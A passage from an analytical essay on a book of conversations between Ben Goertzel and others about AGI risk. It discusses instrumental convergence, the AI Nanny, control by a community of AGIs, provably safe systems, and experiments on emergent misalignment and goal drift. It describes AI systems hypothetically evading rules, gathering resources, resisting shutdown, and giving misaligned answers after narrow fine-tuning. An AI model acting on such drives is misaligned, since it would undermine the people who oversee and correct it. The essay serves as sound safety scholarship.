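A Mickey Mouse machine would be dangerous because it could use the molecules that people are made of, and because people might try to switch it off. Omohundro expected most AIs to share certain aims, such as survival and gaining resources, which he called "basic AI drives". Bostrom called his more general version "instrumental convergence".

Goertzel thought Omohundro's argument was really about evolution. If separate AIs compete for resources, those that protect themselves and gather resources will tend to win. Goertzel doubted the future would look like this and thought AGIs might instead form a "mindplex", a network of minds that are less separate than human minds but not fully merged.

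Muehlhauser also doubted that there would be a population of competing AGIs, but he said the argument had never required one. An intelligent system plans how to achieve its final goals, and the same means are useful in many plans. If its makers added a rule against pursuing those means, a superhuman AGI would realise that it could achieve its goals better by getting around the rule. Muehlhauser gave the example of an AI that would use whatever means necessary to achieve its final goal of solving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics.

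Muehlhauser's answer defeats the objection about competition, since a lone AI on a lifeless planet would still need energy and matter to make Mickey Mouse shapes. His answer is less convincing about rules, because an AI would have a reason to evade a rule that got in its way but not a rule that was part of what it valued. Muehlhauser would reply that nobody knows how to give an AI the right values. That is a separate problem from whether planning leads an AI to seek resources.

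The two then argued over Bostrom's phrase "a wide range of final goals". Bostrom had written that certain means would help with such a range of goals, and concluded that many intelligent agents would probably pursue those means. Goertzel accepted the premise but not the conclusion, because a wide range of possible goals might include few that a real AGI would have. If Bostrom had written "nearly all feasible" goals, Goertzel would have been more willing to accept the conclusion but would have rejected the premise. In 2015 Goertzel asked whether the range was supposed to be 90% or 0.01%, and said nobody knew enough to give even a rough number.

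This is a fair criticism of Bostrom's wording. But the danger requires only that the goals developers are likely to give their systems lead to the same means, not that nearly all feasible goals do. More money and computing power would help with most commercial and military goals. It is harder to say how far an AI would go to get them, since a modest goal may need few resources and seizing more could have serious drawbacks.

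Philosophers still disagree about this. According to *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Gallow argued in 2024 that some means are convergent but that power is not one of them. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) is sceptical that AIs will learn catastrophic goals by accident. In one well-known failure, a simple game-playing AI learned to collect keys when it was supposed to open chests. The paper points out that any current language model could explain why this is a mistake, and that no existing example comes close to the kind of failure needed for catastrophe. But a system that can explain the right goal won't necessarily pursue it, which is the distinction Bostrom was drawing.

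Goertzel's 2015 article also challenged the idea that an AGI would protect its goals. He argued that if AGIs competed, those that insisted on keeping the same goals might lose to those free to create very different and more powerful successors. The argument is plausible, but it relies on competition that he thought unlikely, and he did not show that the winners would be kind to humans.

### Intelligence without fixed goals

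By 2015, Goertzel had come closer to the definition he lacked in 2012 by adopting "open-ended intelligence", an idea from David Weinbaum and Viktoras Veitas of the Global Brain Institute in Brussels. They describe intelligence as a process in which many different agents interact, become better coordinated and combine into new individuals. They see it in evolution, growing brains, beehives and human societies. The process does not need a goal fixed in advance.

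Goertzel argued that human goals shift constantly and have only a limited influence on what people do. It may be possible to describe anyone's behaviour with a utility function, but he compared this to the epicycles that astronomers once added to their models to keep the Earth at the centre. He expected even OpenCog, which he had designed around explicit goals, would only be guided by them. He was especially interested in how children develop, because they come to care about fundamentally different things as they grow. An AGI that maximised its original goals forever would never develop in this sense.

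This explains what Goertzel thinks is missing from a Mickey Mouse machine. But changing the definition of intelligence does not make the machine any less capable. When Shapira described AIs that get better at achieving whatever outcomes they choose, Goertzel agreed that this ability would grow. He compared it to his ability to beat his five-year-old daughter and her friends at tag, which has little to do with what he has achieved in life. The comparison is less reassuring if humans are in the children's position and the AI's goals conflict with theirs.

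Open-ended development could also lead an AI to outgrow its concern for people. Goertzel hopes to avoid this by building AGIs that are "intrinsically cooperative", so he still has to get something about their motives right at the start.

### What experiments on trained models have found

Researchers can now test some of these ideas on language models. In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that training a model on a narrow task can make it behave badly in unrelated areas, which they called emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes how they gave a model extra training on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The model then sometimes praised dictators or recommended crimes when asked about other subjects. It gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% of the time on 48 questions fixed in advance. The effect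 largely disappeared when the researchers presented the same code as material for a security course.

The effect can be larger. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training the model Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial data raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%.

These results fit the orthogonality thesis fairly well. Researchers can make a capable model's apparent values much worse with a small amount of training, so ability alone does not determine values. In 2025 Goertzel argued that language models show that intelligence and values are not orthogonal, partly because training can influence how the models behave, but training can make their behavior worse as well as better.

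These results also give Goertzel some support. Training on bad code changed the models' answers about politics and crime, so engineers cannot swap out a model's values one at a time. The persona study found that a pattern of internal activity, already present before the extra training, was responsible for the effect. Adding this pattern to a model without the extra training made it broadly misaligned, and keeping it out during training prevented the problem. One explanation is that the model treats the bad code as evidence of what sort of author it should imitate. The resulting behaviour resembles that of a human villain, which fits Goertzel's point that AIs built from human culture are not random minds.

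However, misaligned answers are weak evidence of a new final goal. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff et al., 2026) found that the misalignment was broad but uneven across questions. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) adds that two models with the same overall rate of misaligned answers may be misaligned in entirely different ways.

Other experiments have measured drift more directly. In *Technical Report*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) had four language models manage a simulated stock portfolio, with 20 runs for each setting. They told each model either to maximise profits or to minimise carbon emissions, then showed it news and emails that favoured the other goal. The researchers scored drift from 0 (none) to 1 (maximum). When the goal was stated plainly, models told to maximise profits drifted by 0.51 to 0.93, compared with only 0.25 to 0.37 for models told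 to minimise emissions.

Models can drift from their goals, and from some goals more easily than others, much as Goertzel suggested. But the researchers deliberately pushed the models to drift, and stating the goal more forcefully reduced the drift significantly. The researchers also found that drift accompanied a growing tendency to copy earlier patterns as the model's input got longer, which is quite different from an intelligent system outgrowing a stupid goal.

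*Inherited Goal Drift*, a follow-up by Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), found that seven newer models showed essentially no drift over 30 steps of similar pressure, with ten runs per model, while the older GPT-4o-mini did drift. But many of the newer models drifted when they took over a portfolio from GPT-4o-mini after it had gone off course. Only GPT-5.1 consistently resisted across the tests. Some of the others could identify the correct goal but still failed to sell the investments that conflicted with it.

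The improvement is mild evidence against the idea that more capable systems will tend to abandon the goals people give them. It doesn't confirm Muehlhauser's theory that they will protect those goals, because the newer models may have had better training in following instructions. In both studies, the goals also came from a prompt and lasted for a few dozen steps, and the models could not rewrite themselves. To test Goertzel's idea of a stupid goal, researchers would have to give increasingly capable systems a variety of goals, including pointless ones, let them revise those goals, and see which lasted.

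## Other proposals and forecasts in the book

Muehlhauser and Goertzel argued mostly about what an AGI's goals would be like. Steve Omohundro, who spoke with Goertzel about a year earlier, was more interested in how people could influence those goals. Omohundro's conversation with Goertzel came out in April 2011 as *The Global Brain, Existential Risks, and the Future of AGI* (Goertzel, 2011). It is mostly about culture and institutions and never mentions basic AI drives, although the Singularity Institute relied heavily on Omohundro's work on them.

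### What would count as losing humanity

Omohundro disliked the phrase "existential risk" because it implies that people know which existence they are risking. Death and extinction are easy to recognise today, but once people can rewrite their genomes and rebuild their bodies, humanity could change step by step and lose something precious without anyone being able to say when. He thought the biggest risk was that people would fail to identify the qualities they value most, such as love, humour, curiosity and friendship, and that technology would wear those qualities away.

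The usual definition of existential risk covers part of this, because it includes the permanent loss of most of what humanity values, even if nobody dies. Omohundro's objection still has some force, since people would have to agree on what humanity values before they could agree that it was gone. They might disagree, for example, about whether a future full of heavily altered minds was a triumph or an extinction.

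He also worried that trying to measure these qualities precisely could destroy them, much as standardised testing had tended to inhibit creativity and the love of learning in schools. This is awkward for anyone who hopes to give an AGI an exact definition of human welfare, and for Omohundro too. *Singularity Summit Australia Talk* (2011), a July page from his company Self-Aware Systems, proposes that early safe AIs build careful models of human values and design utility functions for later systems, and a utility function is about as precise as a measure of values can get.

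### Teaching values by example

Goertzel wondered whether values like family and poetry mean anything apart from the whole of human culture. A nonhuman AGI might satisfy some abstract definition of poetry and still miss what matters about it. He wasn't sure what he thought of this argument, but Omohundro liked it. Omohundro had begun to think of humanity and its culture as a kind of "global mind" and suggested building AGIs that would preserve and extend that mind instead of imitating individual people.

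Goertzel then proposed teaching AGIs by example. If they lived within human culture, they could absorb its values as children do, without anyone having to write them down. Omohundro agreed and said this might work because culture is well suited to being learned. Every generation has to pass its whole culture on to new minds, so the parts that are hard to learn have died out.

However, it is suited to human children, and an AGI that lacks their inborn instincts might learn exactly what people value without coming to value the same things.

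Omohundro himself worried about speed. He expected AGIs to get faster quickly, which would make it hard to keep their development in step with human society. An AGI that thought a thousand times faster than a person would do 20 years' worth of thinking in about a week, but its human teachers could spend only that week with it.

Large language models are a partial test of the idea. They learn from so much human writing that they pick up a lot of human culture without anyone isolating its values first. But they read about human life without living it, and Omohundro thought moral codes and philosophy were no substitute for that experience.

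### A constitution and the culture around it

Goertzel asked Omohundro to react to two slightly caricatured views. The first was that building a superhuman AGI is a plunge into the unknown, and people can do little to reduce the risk. The second was that people can make disaster very unlikely by engineering or educating the AGI correctly. Omohundro was closer to the second view. He thought people had "tremendous leverage" over how they built the first intelligent machines, and he compared choosing those machines' goals to choosing a country's constitution, which can have an enormous effect on how well people live.

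Goertzel replied that good rules work only in a culture that interprets and applies them sensibly. He cited China and the former Soviet Union, where practice was very different from the formal rules. He said an AGI with excellent rules could similarly go wrong in a bad social environment. Omohundro completely agreed, and said that a society's real rules combine its written laws with its unwritten ones.

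An AGI's first goals would differ from a constitution, which governs people who already have motives and which courts and voters can enforce against them. The goals would be the AGI's motives, so a mistake in them could be harder to correct.

Anthropic, an AI company, has since published a document of roughly the kind Omohundro had in mind, a constitution describing the values and character it wants its Claude models to have. The company uses the text in training. Much of it explains the reasons behind those values and leaves the model to apply them with judgement. Goertzel's reply is relevant here because how a model interprets such a text depends on everything else it has learned.

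Goertzel also asked whether people should fix their own culture before putting an AGI into it. Omohundro hoped for technologies that would first help people with their shared psychological problems and then evolve with them. Goertzel doubted there would be time. He thought people would probably need an advanced AGI to protect them from other technologies, which led him to the idea of an AI Nanny.

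### The AI Nanny

In the April interview, the AI Nanny was a roughly human-level AGI with strong surveillance powers and no ability to modify itself dramatically. It had become a good deal more intelligent by September, when the magazine ran *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (Goertzel, 2011). Goertzel now wanted it somewhat above the human level, perhaps as far above humans as humans are above apes. It would have access to surveillance systems around the world and control a huge number of robots. Its instructions would be to:

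- help abolish disease, involuntary death and shortages of basics such as food and housing
- stop anyone from developing technologies that threatened its ability to do its job
- keep an open mind when thoughtful people suggested that it was misinterpreting its goals
- hand over control of the world to a more intelligent AI within 200 years.

It would have strong inhibitions against changing its goals, rapidly changing its own intelligence, or doing anything that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew about it beforehand.

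Goertzel chose the word "nanny" because a nanny leaves when the children have grown up. The Nanny would delay the Singularity, the point at which AI transforms the world faster than people can follow, until humanity had worked out what kind it wanted. He admitted that the figure of 200 years was arbitrary. In a later journal paper, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (Goertzel, 2012), he also considered a version that would prevent the Singularity permanently.

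Goertzel, who described himself as a rebel who hates bosses, came to the idea of an AI Nanny reluctantly. He thought that, like government, it might be offensive but necessary. He argued that nobody can halt technology, and that as it advances, small groups will be able to do more damage with less money and skill and will be harder to spot in time. He also considered a permanent ban on new technology undesirable, so he thought a temporary guardian was probably worth trying to build.

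This argument works only if a Nanny is much easier to build than a full Friendly AI. Yudkowsky wanted an AI that would keep its good goals while it rewrote itself into something massively more intelligent, and Goertzel said nobody had any idea how to do this. A Nanny would not rewrite itself much, so he considered it "merely" a very difficult engineering problem, which people might solve in a couple of decades with a serious effort.

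Goertzel's GOLEM design was for an AI that rewrites itself, and he admitted that nobody yet had the computing power to run it. In his conversation with Muehlhauser, he still called it greater progress toward Friendly AI than anything the Singularity Institute had published.

### Would the Nanny be any easier?

Anissimov challenged Goertzel's confidence that he could design a Nanny that worked properly. According to the Alignment Forum's entry *Nanny AI*, Muehlhauser and Salamon suggested that building a safe Nanny would require solving most, if not all, of the problems involved in building a safe superintelligence.

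Goertzel complained that their paper gave no reasoning for this. Muehlhauser answered that advanced AIs will want to improve themselves because that would help them achieve their goals, so he doubted that a Nanny would stay as it was. But he agreed that the Nanny idea deserved several papers (Muehlhauser and Goertzel).

The Nanny's makers would still have to choose its goals, though Goertzel may be right that a Nanny which hardly changes itself avoids the problem of keeping goals stable through repeated rewriting. Because it would run the world for up to two centuries, they would have to define what counts as a threat and what a majority "would" oppose. Goertzel conceded that this was a tough problem with no perfect solution. He wanted the Nanny to be open-minded about its mistakes, but acknowledged that it might misinterpret that instruction as well.

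Asked how the Nanny would notice someone building a smarter AI, Goertzel told readers to imagine a highly intelligent person supervising a room full of chimps. If the Nanny were that far ahead of people, supervising it would be even harder, because people would be about as good at it as chimps are at supervising a person.

Goertzel also gave inconsistent accounts of whether an AI keeps its goals. In the 2011 essay, he argued that an AI designed to pursue certain goals would not automatically be inclined to change them. Six months later he told Muehlhauser that highly intelligent systems may naturally drift away from some of their goals. Perhaps he thought only stupid goals were at risk, but then he needed a reason to think the Nanny's goals would last 200 years.

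The politics look at least as hard as the engineering. Goertzel recognised that either one party would have to install the Nanny without asking everyone else, or the most powerful governments would have to cooperate much more closely than they did. He expected cooperation to become easier as the dangers became obvious. But in February 2012, he and Pitt argued that countries would be very unlikely to agree on or enforce a ban on AGI, because each would fear that its rivals were going ahead. Governments that could not agree to a ban seem unlikely to agree to give a machine control of their territory.

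### A global immune system

Omohundro neither endorsed nor rejected the Nanny when Goertzel described it to him. He said the world would need a "global immune system" against accidental or deliberate harm from biotechnology, nanotechnology and similar fields. It would have to be powerful enough to keep people safe but not so powerful that it became a problem itself. He hoped to guarantee this through formal verification, a mathematical proof that a program or piece of hardware meets a specification.

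The immune system is a more modest proposal than the Nanny because it would not need to abolish disease or govern anybody. Omohundro did not think it would be enough alone, since it would do nothing to preserve "the human spirit". Self-Aware Systems places it in a longer sequence, in which the first safe AIs design more powerful safe computing infrastructure that is likely to include the immune system.

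Omohundro has continued this work, and in 2023 he and the physicist Max Tegmark published *Provably Safe Systems*, which presents mathematical proof as the only path to controllable AGI. Their approach relies on proofs usually being much easier to check than to find. An untrusted AI could write a program along with a proof that the program meets a specification, and a simple checker could then confirm the proof.

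That would be very useful wherever people can write the specification. Engineers can specify exactly, for example, that a program must never read a certain part of a computer's memory. But a proof would cover only what the specification included, and nobody can yet state exactly what it means for a global defence system not to become a problem.

### One AGI or many

Goertzel also asked about reducing the risk by creating a community of AGIs that would police one another. Omohundro much preferred this to a single ruling AGI. He thought a "dictatorship" could work but was more fragile, because a mistake in its design might rapidly become irreversible. He suggested limiting how much matter and energy each AGI could use and letting it do as it liked within those limits.

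He saw that coalitions could defeat such a system. If a thousand AGIs each had a thousandth of the available energy, none could overpower the rest, but six hundred acting together might. Someone would also have to enforce the limits, and an enforcer strong enough to beat any coalition would have much of the power that Omohundro did not want to give to a single AGI.

Omohundro's answer was to build agents that *want* to cooperate within a defined social structure. This brings back the problem of giving an AI the right motives, though in an easier form, because a community could survive a few bad members. That advantage depends on the AGIs failing in different ways. If all thousand shared one design, a flaw in one would probably be a flaw in all, and they might find it easy to work together. He called for much more research on possible social structures and their game theory.

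Goertzel's position on a future with multiple AGIs is not entirely clear. In his conversation with Muehlhauser, he doubted that there would be many separate AGIs competing for resources. But Goertzel and Pitt include a "mutually supportive community of AGIs" among their nine recommendations for making a friendly outcome more likely. The two views are compatible if the AGIs cooperate closely enough, although AGIs that cooperate so closely may be worse at keeping one another in check.

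### Heylighen and the global brain

Another of the nine recommendations is to link AGI tightly to the global brain. Goertzel discusses the global brain in his interview with the Belgian systems theorist Francis Heylighen, which is also on the IEET website. Heylighen expected the global brain to become far more intelligent than any single person. Whenever someone did not know what to do, it would suggest a range of approaches, much as a search engine lists results.

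He did not expect superintelligent, autonomous computers in the near term. In his view, real intelligence develops only through constant interaction with a complex environment, and an AGI on a local network could solve few real-life problems without the trillions of pieces of data people have put online. He thought the best way to connect an intelligent system with the world was through everyone's phones and sensors, which would make it part of the global brain. He also thought technological progress would follow an S-shaped curve and might have stopped accelerating around 2000.

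If Heylighen was right, an AGI that turned against humanity would be attacking the source of its own abilities. Goertzel disagreed, and thought AGIs would come to dominate the global brain, use it as an incubator, and in some cases leave the human world behind. He saw no clear reason why this would have to destroy humanity.

Heylighen was right about the data, since today's language models depend on a vast amount of human writing. But a model can keep what it has learned after training ends, so it could need people's knowledge at one stage without needing people forever. An AGI deeply connected to everyone's phones would also have many ways to influence people.

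Goertzel raised a milder version of this last worry, that a well-organised global brain might steer people's unconscious choices much more effectively than their present surroundings do, while they still felt free. Heylighen replied that people would have as much freedom as they wanted, because they could always examine a recommendation and reject it. Goertzel pointed out that Google does not explain its rankings, and suspected that the global brain might lead nearly everyone to stop wanting the freedom to question it. Heylighen agreed that commercial secrecy was a major obstacle.

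### Open source, bans and war

The book lists a short conversation with Joel Pitt under the title "The Benefits of Open Source for AGI". In their joint paper, Goertzel and Pitt say their intuition is that open development is probably safer than secret development, but admit they cannot prove it. They argue that open projects get more criticism, which helps people find mistakes, and avoid giving control to a self-appointed elite, whose leaders might become corrupt or whose members might defect with the technology.

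One objection is that terrorists could copy the code. Goertzel and Pitt answered that dangerous knowledge is already public and that terrorist groups rarely use it, apparently because few of their members have the skills to turn it into working technology. They conceded that nobody knows how much this lack of skills protects people. It would protect them much less if an AGI could do the skilled work itself.

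They also wanted advanced AGI sooner rather than later, because they feared that computers would otherwise become powerful enough for people with little interest in ethics to rush ahead by brute force. They thought a government ban was unlikely to stop this, partly because nobody can say exactly where ordinary AI ends and dangerous AGI begins. A workshop of about a dozen AGI experts had recently tried to devise tests for progress toward AGI without reaching definitive conclusions. A failed ban might also move the work to countries that cared less about safety.

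Hugo de Garis expected the argument over whether to build artilects to end in a war that would kill billions, a forecast he had already set out in *The Artilect War* (de Garis, 2001). The two sides are the Terrans, who put humanity's survival first, and the Cosmists, who would accept humanity's disappearance if its successors were greater beings. De Garis thinks superhuman minds would be very unlikely to care about people, and points to how people treat less intelligent creatures.

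A third group, the Cyborgists, hope to avoid the choice by merging with machines. According to Goertzel, de Garis considers this largely a delusion because the known laws of physics would in principle allow a grain of sand to do far more computation than the whole human race, so the human part of any hybrid would soon be irrelevant. But the size of the human part does not determine whether the hybrid would keep human values, which is presumably what many Cyborgists care about.

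The war forecast also depends on people taking sides according to what they think of artilects. Goertzel and Pitt expected countries to compete to build AGI for economic advantage, and that rivalry could lead to war even if there were no Cosmists. Goertzel thought that if someone worked out how to build a Friendly AI, it would satisfy all but the most extreme people on both sides.

### Machine morality

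Goertzel's conversation with Paul Werbos, "Will Humanity Survive?", appears in the book just before his interview with the ethicist Wendell Wallach. Wallach and his co-author Colin Allen had argued that machine ethics would need to combine formal rules with learning from experience. Goertzel and Pitt cite this position with approval, and it is close to what Goertzel and Omohundro concluded about constitutions and culture.

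In an extract in Moral Machines' *Wallach in H+ Magazine* (2011), Goertzel asked whether a program as smart as a human would have to be conscious. Wallach, who had been meditating for 43 years, called consciousness "an expression of relationship" and thought some aspects of it might be unique to living things. He suspected that robots without bodily emotions or conscious awareness would fail to deal satisfactorily with people in complex situations. Without emotional and moral intelligence, they would be "dumber in some respects".

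If Wallach was right, a morally blind AI could not outdo humans at everything, and it might handle people too clumsily to take control from them. But dealing with people successfully requires understanding what they feel and value, which a skilled con artist can do without sharing their values.
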